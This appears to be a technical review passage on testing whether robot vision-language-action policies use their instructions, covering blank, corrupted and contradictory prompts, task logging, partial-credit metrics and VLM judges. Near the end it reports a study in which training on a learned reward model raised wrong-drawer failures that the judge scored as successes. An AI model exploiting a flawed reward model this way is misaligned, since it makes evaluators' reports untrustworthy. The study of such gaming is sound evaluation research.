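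On Goal, a score of 10% suggests that the robot performs an arbitrary task when its instruction is missing, while a score of 0% suggests that it stalls, wanders or fumbles. The latter might be preferable on a real robot if it means standing still.

### Where the studies disagree

π0.5 scores 56.6% on Object in the test by Fang and colleagues and 31.6% in the one by Grant and colleagues. An earlier run by the second group, with 50 episodes instead of 500, gave 22.0%. Several differences in set-up could contribute:

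- **Starting states.** In their 500-episode run, Grant and colleagues started all 50 episodes of a task from the same saved state. The run therefore covers only ten arrangements of objects, and one unlucky arrangement can lower the score by up to ten points.
- **Removal of the text.** Grant and colleagues supplied an empty string, while Fang and colleagues may have dropped the text tokens.
- **Weights and software.** Fang and colleagues used the officially released LIBERO weights. Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 in LeRobot, an open-source robotics library.
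- **Actions per image.** The public π0.5 configuration that Ide and colleagues tested carries out 50 actions before it takes a new image, or 2.5 seconds of simulated movement. An Object episode of 280 steps then gives the policy only six looks at the scene. The LIBERO example from π0.5's developers uses five actions.

The step limit probably doesn't explain the difference in results on Object, because Grant and colleagues stopped episodes after 300 steps, slightly more than the 280 that Ide and colleagues allowed. It could matter on Long, where Ide and colleagues allowed 520 steps and the two π0.5 results are 71.6% and 56.6%.

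Ide and colleagues also used a LeRobot version of π0.5, with 50 actions per image. Their blank score on Goal was 4.8%, close to the 5.8% of Grant and colleagues, while Fang and colleagues got 10.2%. Both LeRobot results are also lower with normal instructions, at 87.4% and 92.6% compared with 98.0%. Something in the LeRobot set-up, perhaps the long stretches of movement between images, may therefore weaken π0.5 with or without an instruction.

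That still leaves most of the Object gap unexplained. The two studies differ by 7 points on Object with instructions and by 25 without them. To explain the gap, execution settings would have to hurt performance much more when the text is missing, and none of these studies measured whether they do. Running the same weights with 10 and 50 actions per image, and with an empty string and dropped tokens, would separate two of the suspected causes.

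The two studies also differ on OpenVLA-OFT, but only on Spatial, where it scores 83.2% with a blank instruction in one study and 58.0% in the other. The lower figure comes from 50 episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 71%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. On Object and Goal, the studies differ by only about two points.

The other disagreement is about which suites' scores fall. Fei and colleagues write that OpenVLA-OFT's score fell significantly only on Long, and suggest that longer tasks require more guidance from the instruction. Fang and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT loses 9.5 points on Long, 14.4 on Spatial and 87.9 on Goal. π0.5's highest score with a blank instruction is on Long. Task length therefore doesn't seem to determine how much a policy needs its instruction. Some loss on Long is unavoidable because two of its tasks share a scene.

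The two studies used different weights. Fang and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites, while Fei and colleagues list that kind of version separately from OpenVLA-OFT. This might explain a difference on Long or Spatial, but not on Goal, where the camera image doesn't show which of the ten tasks the tester wants. Either the policy got information about the task from something other than the image, or the statement that it scored lower only on Long is wrong. Recording the exact text that reaches the policy would rule out the first possibility.

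### What high and low scores prove

A high score with a blank instruction shows that the policy did not need the instruction to succeed in those scenes. The policy received no text, so neither language understanding nor keyword matching can explain the result.

Success with a blank instruction doesn't by itself show that a policy ignores the instructions it does receive, because it could follow the text when there is some and rely on the scene when there isn't. π0.5 seems to do a little of both. In one study it completed more than half of the Object episodes without an instruction, yet when Xie and Alanwar asked for a different grocery, it sometimes fetched it. Fei and colleagues write that OpenVLA-OFT in practice disregards language. This is probably right on Object, but the evidence comes from their swapped instructions, which the policy almost never followed.

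A low score with a blank instruction proves less than a high one. On Goal, policies are bound to score low without an instruction, so a low score there adds nothing to the evidence from their high scores with instructions.

On Object, the scene identifies the target, so a low score can't come from missing information about the task. π0 still drops to 26.8% and SmolVLA to zero. These policies need some text to act properly, and there are several possible reasons. They may use the instruction to choose the object, or only as a label, like the task numbers that Jiang and colleagues used. Or an empty prompt may disturb the part of the network that generates movements.

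The success rate also can't show whether the robot chose the wrong object or handled the right one badly. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials in scenes from the Spatial suite. Without an instruction, most of the grasps were still around the object from the training task. In some of the failed episodes, the robot may therefore have chosen the right bowl but mishandled it.

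For the same reasons, the size of the drop without text is a poor way to rank policies by how well they follow instructions. In the first table, π0 drops by 76 points on average and π0.5 by 45. But when Fang and colleagues asked for a different object in familiar scenes, the two policies touched the requested object at similar rates, π0 in 28.8% of episodes and π0.5 in 30.8%.

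## Replacing the instruction with nonsense, shuffled words or an impossible request

A corrupted instruction removes only part of the information in the text, such as the word order or a task the robot can carry out, whereas an empty instruction removes all of it. Testers can therefore use corrupted instructions to find out which part a policy's behaviour depends on. The simulator still checks whether the robot has completed the original task.

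| Corruption | Example for the soup task | What it removes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | "xxx" | All meaning | Stay still or ask |
| Shuffled words | "basket the soup in put the" | Word order | Do the task if the meaning is still clear |
| Random sentence | "The rusty trophy is resting next to the umbrella" | Relevance | Stay still or ask |
| Replaced noun or absent object | "Put the volcano in the basket" | Feasibility | Refuse |

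LIBERO's demonstrations teach only one of these responses, doing the task, so a policy that carries on after a corrupted instruction has not failed at anything it was taught. OpenVLA-OFT's output format also makes refusing harder. The model returns only movements, so it can't ask a question or report that an object is missing, and it could refuse only by predicting almost no movement.

Testers can also paraphrase or negate the instruction, which keeps the text meaningful. In *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), the rate of stable placements differed by 12.2 points between two equivalent wordings. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) examines negated instructions.

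### Gibberish and shuffled words

Zhou and colleagues gave a robot "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx" in place of an instruction to put salad dressing in the basket. The robot followed nearly the same path as before and still went for the dressing. They present this as a qualitative example and give no success rate, so it shows that gibberish can leave the behaviour unchanged, but not how often. The task also comes from the Object suite, where the task can be inferred from the scene.

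Shuffling keeps every word and destroys only the order. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO with several kinds of damaged text:

| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.15% | 95.15% |
| Shuffled words | 89.35% | 95.20% |
| Words masked, lightest level | 72.65% | 92.65% |
| Words masked, heaviest level | 7.80% | 55.45% |
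| Generic command that names no task | 26.25% | 46.90% |
| Empty | 25.20% | 50.05% |

Both policies perform much worse when the text is missing, but little or no worse when its words are shuffled. Tolerating shuffled words is not necessarily a fault, since a person could guess what "basket the soup in put the" means, and LIBERO's tasks hardly depend on word order. No two of the ten Goal instructions contain the same set of words, so a policy can tell them apart without using word order. Testing whether a policy uses word order would require a pair of instructions such as "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the plate on the bowl", with both tasks feasible in the same scene.

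Some policies do respond to order. In *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026), a fixed shuffle of one instruction's words changed the movements that an endoscopy policy predicted.

The masking results help show whether success falls because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar, which blank instructions alone leave unclear. A heavily masked instruction contains at least as much information as a blank one, yet π0 succeeds much less often with it (7.80% compared with 25.20%). Missing information can't explain that difference, so the unfamiliar text itself must disrupt π0. The same effect does not appear in π0.5.

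### Random sentences and random nouns

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested grammatical text that has nothing to do with the task. For the random-sentence condition, they replaced the instruction with one of ten sentence templates, filled in at random from lists of 99 nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives. Some of the sentences are statements and others are commands, such as to find one random object and bring it to another.

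For the random-noun condition, they kept the sentence and replaced its object names with random nouns.

They ran both conditions on π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. World-action models learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. Each cell in the table gives the success rates with the original instruction, random nouns and a random sentence, in that order. The last column is for the standard version of RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 two-armed tasks.

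| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4% | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9% | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7% | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6% | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2% | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8% | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0% | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6% | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4% |
| FastWAM | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4% | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0% | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8% | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6% | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0% |
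| LingBot-VA | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2% | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2% | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0% | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8% | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6% |

Replacing the instruction with a random sentence has much the same effect as leaving it blank. On LIBERO-Goal, the policies score between 4.0% and 12.0%, close to the 10% ceiling for a policy without instructions. On the other three LIBERO suites, where a policy can infer nearly every task from the scene, they score between 37.4% and 87.0%, which is still at least 13 percentage points below their normal scores.

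With random nouns, π0.5 still succeeds in 96.6% of Object episodes, but such scores are weaker evidence that policies ignore their instructions than they seem. The procedure replaces only nouns on a fixed list of 45, which doesn't include soup, milk, ketchup, dressing or juice. In five of the ten Object tasks, the instruction therefore still names the target, and only the word "basket" changes. A policy could read "pick up the milk and place it in the volcano", fetch the milk and put it in the only container available.

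The list also matters on Goal. It doesn't include "stove", so "turn on the stove" stays the same. "Wine" and all the verbs and prepositions are also unchanged. The unchanged words are enough to tell the ten Goal instructions apart, which probably explains why π0.5 reaches 81.5% with random nouns but only 11.7% with a random sentence.

On RoboTwin, Jiang, Cao and colleagues looked up the objects in each episode and replaced every mention of them, which makes this the cleaner test. The four policies lost between 10.3 and 12.5 points, so the object names had some effect, but most of the successes didn't depend on them.

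### Requests that contradict the scene

A request for an absent object is clear and grammatical but can't be carried out. Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene but kept the instruction to fetch it. The robot reached for the dressing's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there, the robot grasped the soup. Like the gibberish example, these are illustrated cases without success rates.

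Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, measured how often such things happen. Their benchmark, ICBench, leaves the scene alone and changes a few words so that the instruction no longer fits it. There are four kinds of change:

- **Wrong object attribute.** "Pick up the black bowl" becomes "pick up the white bowl", and there is no white bowl.
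- **Wrong destination attribute.** The plate becomes a black plate, which doesn't exist either.
- **Both attributes wrong.** The robot should put a white bowl on a black plate.
- **Wrong spatial relation.** "On" becomes "under", where the robot can't put the object.

They applied these changes to the 30 tasks in Spatial, Object and Goal and ran 50 episodes for each version of a task. Their measure, the Linguistic Grounding Score, is the drop in success on the original task:

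$$\mathrm{LGS}=\mathrm{SR}(\ell)-\mathrm{SR}(\tilde\ell)$$

Here $\mathrm{SR}(\ell)$ is the success rate with the normal instruction and $\mathrm{SR}(\tilde\ell)$ is the rate with an instruction that contradicts the scene. Zhang and colleagues expect a policy that follows language to fail or abstain when given the contradictory instruction, so its score would equal its normal success rate. A policy that ignores the text would score about zero.

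| Policy | Suite | Normal | Wrong object | Wrong destination | Both wrong | Wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Spatial | 96.8% | 90.4% | 96.2% | 89.8% | 92.4% |
| π0 | Object | 98.8% | 93.8% | 90.2% | 98.2% | 91.6% |
| π0 | Goal | 95.8% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 88.2% | 76.4% |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 97.4% | 96.2% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.4% | 96.2% | 90.4% | 96.4% | 88.2% |
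| π0.5 | Goal | 97.6% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.4% | 97.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 90.2% |

In 31 of the 36 contradictory conditions, the policy still completed the original task at least 90% of the time. The largest Linguistic Grounding Score was 19.4 points, for π0 on Goal with the wrong spatial relation. With 500 episodes per condition, differences of up to about two points may be due to chance, and most of OpenVLA-OFT's results fall within that range. On a real arm, π0 also often put a blue cube in a drawer when the instruction named a different kind of cube or an impossible position, though Zhang and colleagues don't report the rate.

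The Goal results don't fit their description of this behaviour as "linguistic blindness", or their conclusion that the policies largely ignore instructions. In the test by Fang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 10.0% of Goal episodes without an instruction, yet it succeeds in 97.8% when the instruction names the wrong colour. It must be getting the choice of task from the text, but it doesn't check whether the rest of the instruction fits the scene. On Object, π0 similarly needs some text, though the text doesn't have to be correct. It scored 26.8% without an instruction and scores at least 90.2% with a contradictory one.

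Completing the task may also not always be wrong. Someone asked to put a bowl on the black plate, when the only plate on the table is another colour, might reasonably assume that the speaker had misremembered and use that plate. A request to put a bottle under a cabinet that stands flat on the table can't be reinterpreted this way, so the wrong-relation condition is the clearest of the four.

### Why a failure isn't a refusal

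A high Linguistic Grounding Score can also be misleading, because the score counts every failure as a sign of grounding, including episodes in which the robot reaches for the original object and drops it.

To separate the two cases, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) wrote 1,413 impossible versions of LIBERO tasks for *ConflictVLA-Bench*. The instructions contradict themselves, name absent objects, assume a false spatial relation, or ask for something physically impossible. The same policy also runs the valid version of each task from the same starting state. Hou and colleagues analyse a failure on an impossible request only if the policy succeeded at the valid version, which rules out policies that can't do the task.

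One measure compares the two runs by dividing the distance the gripper moves toward the original target in the impossible run, $A^-$, by the same distance in the valid run, $A^+$, and capping the result at 1. A policy that stayed still would score zero, while one that moved to the target and then mishandled it would score close to 1.

Across eight policies, impossible requests lowered completion of the original task by at least 17.3 points, and by 56.2 points for OpenVLA. In many of the failed episodes, the robot still approached the original target, followed a similar path at first and hardly reduced its movements, a pattern Hou and colleagues call "Failed Persistence". Success rate doesn't capture this behaviour, so judging by it alone makes these policies seem much more responsive than the ones in ICBench.

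The similar path at the start is the weakest evidence, because a robot may begin many different tasks in the same scene with much the same movement. The robot's approach to the original target is stronger evidence.

Hou and colleagues also tried prompting the policies to check the request and not act if something was wrong. This didn't consistently reduce the behaviour, and some policies did worse on valid tasks with the prompt. That is unsurprising for policies whose fine-tuning never paired such a warning with standing still.

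A policy probably has to be trained to refuse. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of abstention in robotic agents, lists missing objects, physical impossibility, contradictions and false premises among the cases where an agent should not act. Hou and colleagues cite work by Hsieh and colleagues, who trained a VLA policy to detect false premises and respond with a clarification or correction before acting.

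However, giving agents the option to refuse can make them give up too early. *VLN-NF* (2026) found this after simply adding an explicit "not found" output for absent targets to navigation agents. A test of refusal therefore also needs feasible requests, because otherwise a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

### Harmless text that breaks a policy

A policy can also be too sensitive to text. Ide and colleagues studied a fault in LIBERO-Plus, the altered version of LIBERO by Fei and colleagues. The software that generates its tasks leaves its settings in the instruction. For example, the policy receives "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" after the request to put the soup in the basket. Such text appears in 8,493 of the 10,030 tasks, or 84.7%. Users had already reported the fault and measured its effect on one policy.

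Ide and colleagues removed the settings and reran ten policies on the same scenes. SmolVLA improved by 17.7 to 40.8 points, depending on the suite. SmolVLA-LP, a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data, improved by 28.4 to 51.7 points. The other eight policies changed by at most 8.2 points. On the Object suite, SmolVLA-LP rose from 7.3% to 59.0% and went from 36.5 points behind π0 to 12.4 points ahead.

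Removing the settings also shortens the instruction, so the improvement could come from its length instead of its content. To test this, Ide and colleagues added as many neutral words to the repaired instructions as they had removed. If the settings themselves had caused the failures, success should have stayed high. On a sample of 100 Object tasks, SmolVLA-LP succeeded in 10.0% of episodes with the original instructions, 62.3% with the repaired ones and 11.3% with the neutral words added. Adding these words to the repaired instructions lowered success for both SmolVLA policies on all four suites, by 11.7 to 51.0 percentage points.

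The loss therefore didn't require the numbers and code words in the settings. The filler usually has fewer tokens than the text it replaces, but this strengthens the conclusion, because a shorter addition causes nearly as large a loss. Truncation isn't the cause either. Both SmolVLA policies cut instructions off after 48 tokens, but only one of the 10,002 distinct original instructions was longer than that.

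The effect doesn't depend on LIBERO-Plus. Ide and colleagues added neutral adverbs to the normal instructions of LIBERO's Object suite, so that a request might end in "instead presumably":

| Policy | No extra words | 2 words | 8 words | 32 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 69.0% | 37.2% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| π0.5 | 83.2% | 82.6% | 81.0% | 66.8% |
| π0 | 65.4% | 60.6% | 64.8% | 59.6% |
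| X-VLA | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

Adding two adverbs to the instruction lowered SmolVLA-LP's score by 76.0 points. The particular words matter little. Some of the twenty adverbs, such as "instead" and "otherwise", might slightly alter the request, but SmolVLA-LP still lost 69.1 points on average when Ide and colleagues repeated the test with pairs drawn from 200 ordinary words, such as "volcano" and "violin".

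Despite these failures, both SmolVLA policies can use instructions. In Goal's shared scene, they usually perform a different task when they receive that task's instruction. But adding two neutral words to the correct instruction lowers SmolVLA's success in that scene from 77.6% to 16.0%. A policy can therefore distinguish ten familiar instructions and still fail when the ending of one changes slightly. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) shows that a single edit that preserves the goal can also significantly change the success rates of π0 and π0.5.

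### Interpreting a changed or unchanged score

Comparing a policy's scores with and without corrupted text measures its sensitivity to that particular corruption. The comparison alone doesn't show whether the policy understands its instructions. Someone who understood them would ignore two stray adverbs and question a request for a white bowl that isn't there. SmolVLA-LP fails when the adverbs are added, while OpenVLA-OFT carries on with the task when asked for the missing bowl. A measure that treats any drop in success as a sign of grounding would rate SmolVLA-LP as better grounded, even though both policies respond incorrectly.

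The fault in LIBERO-Plus also affects the benchmark's best-known result about language. Fei and colleagues found that rewriting the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average over ten policies, the second-smallest loss among their seven kinds of change, and described the policies as largely insensitive to language. The fault affects the tasks this loss is compared with, such as those with altered cameras, lighting or layouts, but not directly the 1,537 tasks with rewritten instructions, which contain no leftover settings. In the affected tasks, a policy has to cope with both the visual change and the leftover text, so part of the loss that appears to come from vision may come from language.

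How much this matters depends on the policy. Removing the settings raised OpenVLA-OFT's success by at most 4.4 points, and Fei and colleagues base most of their argument on that policy. Their experiments with blank and swapped instructions also don't rely on the comparison with visual changes. The ranking of the seven changes is less certain. Changing the lighting lowered success by an average of 29.6 points, only about four more than rewriting the instruction did. If the original runs contained the same stray text as the released benchmark, a modest effect on the other policies could reverse that order. Ide and colleagues did not test most of those policies.

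The average also obscures large differences. "Largely insensitive" does not describe π0 or OpenVLA well, because with rewritten instructions π0's score fell from 94.2% to 61.0% and OpenVLA's from 76.5% to 26.8%.

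## Recording which task the robot performed

If a tester asks for the milk and the robot doesn't deliver it, the success rate alone doesn't show whether the robot delivered a different item, such as the soup, dropped the milk, or never moved. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to record what the robot did in each episode.

A robot's success rate can rise even as it makes more wrong choices. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores images of an attempt against a written task. Training raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead, from 14.1% to 25.0%. Checking only the middle drawer would have shown the improvement and missed the increase in wrong choices. The policy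 received no instruction, so this wasn't a test of instruction following.

### What to log in each episode

In simulation, a tester can tell the outcomes apart with a fuller log:

1. List every task that is feasible in the scene and write a success predicate for each.
2. Evaluate all the predicates in the starting state, and exclude or flag any that are already true.
3. Run the episode to the full step limit, evaluate all the predicates after every action, and note when each first becomes true.
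4. Record which objects the gripper touches, and in what order.
5. Record the final state and which predicates still hold.

The third step requires changing the simulator's normal behaviour. LIBERO ends an episode as soon as the original predicate is true, so it does not record anything the robot does afterwards.

Ide and colleagues followed a shorter version of this procedure on LIBERO's Goal suite. In each episode, they gave the policy the instruction for a different task and checked the predicates for both the instructed task and the original task after every action. They counted a task as completed only if its predicate was false at the start and became true within the step limit. Episodes in which a task's predicate was already true could not count as completions of that task but stayed in the total, which could lower its completion rate.

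Two predicates are enough to compare the instructed task with the original one, but they can't explain every failure. π0 completed neither task in 24.2% of these episodes, and without the other eight predicates we can't tell whether it completed a third task or none.

Some predicates need a threshold. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the upper drawer was already partly open, so they counted the robot as having opened it only if it moved more than 20 mm further. They still found the increase in wrong-drawer failures when they varied the threshold from 5 to 40 mm. Predicates can also overlap. A robot that turns on the stove and puts a pot on it has also completed the task "turn on the stove", so the log should include both tasks.

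### Comparing instructed and performed tasks

The log can be summarized in a table with a row for each instructed task and a column for each performed task. **All the numbers in the following table are invented.** Two imaginary policies are tested in a scene with soup, milk and ketchup, where soup is the training task. Each policy receives each instruction 50 times. If a policy completes more than one task in an episode, the table includes only the first.

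| Policy | Instruction | Soup delivered | Milk delivered | Ketchup delivered | No task completed | Instructed object touched first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Soup | 48 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| A | Milk | 47 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | Ketchup | 46 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | Soup | 19 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 47 |
| B | Milk | 2 | 16 | 1 | 31 | 44 |
| B | Ketchup | 3 | 0 | 15 | 32 | 45 |

Each policy completes the instructed task in 50 of 150 episodes, or 33.3%. Policy A gets this score by almost always delivering soup. Policy B usually reaches for the right object but often drops it.

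The faithful rate $F$ and the biased rate $B$ separate the two. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of episodes with instruction $i$ in which the robot performed task $j$, let $N_i$ be the number of episodes with instruction $i$, and let $t$ be the training task:

$$F=\frac{\sum_{i\ne t} n_{ii}}{\sum_{i\ne t} N_i},\qquad B=\frac{\sum_{i\ne t} n_{it}}{\sum_{i\ne t} N_i}$$

The sums leave out the soup instruction because, under that instruction, delivering soup is both the instructed task and the habit. Policy A has a faithful rate of 2% and a biased rate of 93%, while Policy B's rates are 31% and 5%.

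The chance level is also 33.3% for a policy that picks one of the three tasks at random and always completes it. By that standard, neither policy seems to use its instructions. But policy B rarely completes anything, so the comparison is unfair to it. Suppose a policy ignores the instruction and completes task $j$ in a share $q_j$ of episodes, whatever the tester asks for. If the test uses all $K$ instructions equally often, the expected success rate is

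$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j$$

The sum is the share of episodes in which the policy completes any of the tasks. For policy A this share is 143 out of 150, which gives an adjusted chance level of 31.8%, close to its actual score of 33.3%. Policy B completes a task in 57 episodes, so its adjusted chance level is 12.7%. Its actual score is more than two and a half times as high.

Fang and colleagues published a table of this kind for a real arm running π0.5. Each cell shows how often the robot attempted a task and how often it succeeded. In one scene with three identical cups, the fine-tuning data had 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one for each of the other two. When asked for the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in eight of ten trials and picked it up every time. It tried the left cup twice and succeeded once. The 10% success rate alone would have looked like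 poor grasping. A separate "Fail" column covers trials in which the robot stayed idle or did not clearly approach any object.

### Giving credit for part of a task

Policy B shows why a test should record whether the robot made the right choice, even if it failed to complete the task, as well as whether it completed the task. Three benchmarks record the robot's choice in different ways.

LIBERO-CF, the swapped-instruction benchmark of Fang and colleagues, measures the grounding rate, which is the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction. Fang and colleagues report this rate and the success rate separately for the instructed task and the scene's training task.

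In RoboFollow, Guo and colleagues divide a task into up to three stages: going to the right object, carrying out the action, and what happens afterwards. The Intent Score gives credit at each stage if the robot goes for the correct object, place, route or branch of an "if" instruction, even if it handles the object badly. The Execution Score gives credit for physically completing each stage. A finishing stage is worth 20% of the score, and the robot earns it by not starting anything unrelated once the task is done.

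Zhao and colleagues use a simpler score in InstructMove. For picking up an object, it is

$$S=\frac{R+L}{2}$$

Here $R$, for reach, is 1 if the gripper comes within a set distance of the instructed object, and $L$, for lift, is 1 if it grasps and raises that object. Each is otherwise 0. Tasks that also require placing the object have four parts worth a quarter each: reaching the object, lifting it, reaching the destination and placing the object there.

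| Measure | Errors it detects | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success, faithful and biased | Completing the training task instead | Fumbling the right object, doing a third task |
| Grounding rate, faithful and biased | Going for the training object instead | Accidental contact, choosing a third object, mistakes after contact |
| Intent Score | Wrong object, route or order, and failing to stop | Which wrong task the robot did |
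| Execution Score | Poor grasping or placing | Whether a low score began with a wrong choice |
| Reach and lift | Failing to lift the right object after reaching it | Which other object the robot took |

Averaging reach and lift into one score loses much of the benefit of recording them separately. On InstructMove's attribute tasks, GR00T N1.7 reached the instructed object in 76% of episodes and lifted it in 7%, for a score of 0.41. Motus, a world-action model, reached it in only 69% but lifted it in 17%, which gave it a higher score of 0.43.

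A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the formula gives it both to a robot that lifts the wrong object and to one that never moves. Zhao and colleagues looked at the 18 episodes of one test in which π0.5 failed to reach the instructed object. In most of them, the robot had lifted something else, usually an object that resembled the target in colour, shape or use. When asked for a yellow lemon, for example, it went for a yellow lotion bottle.

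RoboFollow's third measure, the Completion Rate, is less strict about stopping. For tasks that only involve picking something up, an episode counts as complete if the Intent and Execution Scores are both at least 0.8. A robot can pass with no marks for the finishing stage if it gets full marks for everything else. The Completion Rate can exceed the Intent Score. On familiar spatial tasks, FastWAM had a Completion Rate of 94.4% and an Intent Score of 83.1%. This gap would arise if the robot often completed the task and then kept going.

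### Accidental contact, wrong routes and late mistakes

On CF-Spatial, the part of LIBERO-CF in which the robot must fetch an object that was previously in the background, π0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of episodes and the training object in 37.1%. The two rates add up to 108%, so the robot touched both objects in at least 8.0% of episodes and possibly as many as 37.1%. An episode counts toward the grounding rate even if the gripper only brushes against the right bowl on its way to the wrong one.

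Recording the first object touched helps, but first contact can be accidental. Closing the gripper on an object and lifting it is better evidence of a choice. A tester should take contacts from the simulator's state rather than from video. *SafeStage* (2026), which compares automatic safety checks with human reviewers, notes that brief contacts may be hard to see in rendered footage.

InstructMove's distance rule has a similar weakness, since a gripper heading for one object may pass close to its neighbour. When Zhao and colleagues left the instruction empty, π0.5 came within the set distance of at least one object in all 100 episodes. They also warn against comparing the rate at which it lifted any object in these episodes with the rate at which it lifted the instructed object in normal ones, because the episodes with an empty instruction ran to the step limit, while normal episodes could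 end as soon as the robot lifted the target.

A robot can also reach the required final state in the wrong way. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they reversed the order in the instruction, the robot often still placed the apple first. Both orders leave the same fruit on the tray, so a predicate that checks only the final positions would accept either. Recording when each condition became true would reveal the mistake. RoboFollow includes instructions to avoid passing over a certain coloured slab, and checking these requires a record of the path as well.

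When Fang and colleagues asked only for the apple, the robot frequently went on to add the banana. This would have counted as a success if the episode had ended once the apple was on the tray, but as a failure if the check had come at the end and required an otherwise empty tray. Reporting both whether the task was ever complete and whether the final state is correct avoids having to choose between the two criteria.

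Putting each attempt in only one category can also hide extra actions. Luo and colleagues label an attempt a wrong-object failure only if the requested task fails, so a robot that opens both drawers counts as successful. They therefore also counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, and the share of such attempts rose by 15.7 points during training. Wrong-object failures account for 10.9 of those points. The other 4.8 points are successes that also opened the wrong drawer, equal to nearly half of the apparent 10.2-point gain in success.

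### Vision-language models as judges

Real-world tests usually lack success predicates, and watching every recording takes a long time. Researchers therefore increasingly show a vision-language model the instruction and some images of the attempt, and ask whether the robot succeeded. Most of these models return a yes, a no or a score, without identifying the task the robot performed. To fill in a table of instructed and performed tasks, a tester would have to ask about each feasible task separately.

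*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. The judges tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts touch, but they were reliable when the outcome depended on which object had moved.

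Newer models have done better in a familiar setting. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 93.3% for GPT-6 Astra on 268 attempts by a small robot arm, using four images per attempt. Chen's own model, which counts doing the wrong task as a failure, reached 95.2% with ten images and extra camera views. Its accuracy fell to 78.2% on attempts from laboratories and robots absent from its robot training. Chen also collected 200 videos from the public and excluded 65 from the accuracy figures because the outcome was unclear to the person labelling them.

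Judges can err in either direction, so a tester can't assume that a judge's success rate is too high or too low without checking it against known outcomes. In *OSCAR* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 real-robot videos. It accepted only 10% of the failures but missed 34% of the successes, the opposite of the tendency in FailBench. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 agreed with the simulator's success predicates on 81.6% of 256 videos.

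Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how a judge handles swapped instructions, because it depends on the kinds of failure in the test. Luo and colleagues measured Robometer with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.850 for all failures but only 0.539 for failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. Such failures made up about 17% of the total, so the AUROC for the remaining failures must have been about 0.91:

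$$0.850\approx 0.17\times 0.539+0.83\times 0.91$$

Robometer was good at recognising attempts that achieved little, and these attempts dominated the average. In another set of drawer attempts, its estimated probability of success exceeded the published threshold of 0.6 in 89% of failures involving the wrong drawer, compared with 73% of real successes.

This seems to contradict the finding by Navasardyan and colleagues that judges are reliable when the outcome depends on which object moved. The similarity of the objects may explain the difference. Two drawers in one cabinet differ only in position, and Luo and colleagues note that vision-language models have known weaknesses with spatial references. Robometer was also not among the 13 judges in FailBench.

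More recent general-purpose models can make the same kind of mistake. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) shows an attempt in which the robot drops a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna kept raising their progress scores, and Claude's reached the maximum. This is a single example, seen from the robot's wrist camera, and doesn't establish an error rate. In another example, most judges gave a successful attempt less credit when their camera view didn't show the object going into the drawer. Judges can also misjudge how much of a task is complete. *RoboReward* (2026) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy above the towel where it belonged.

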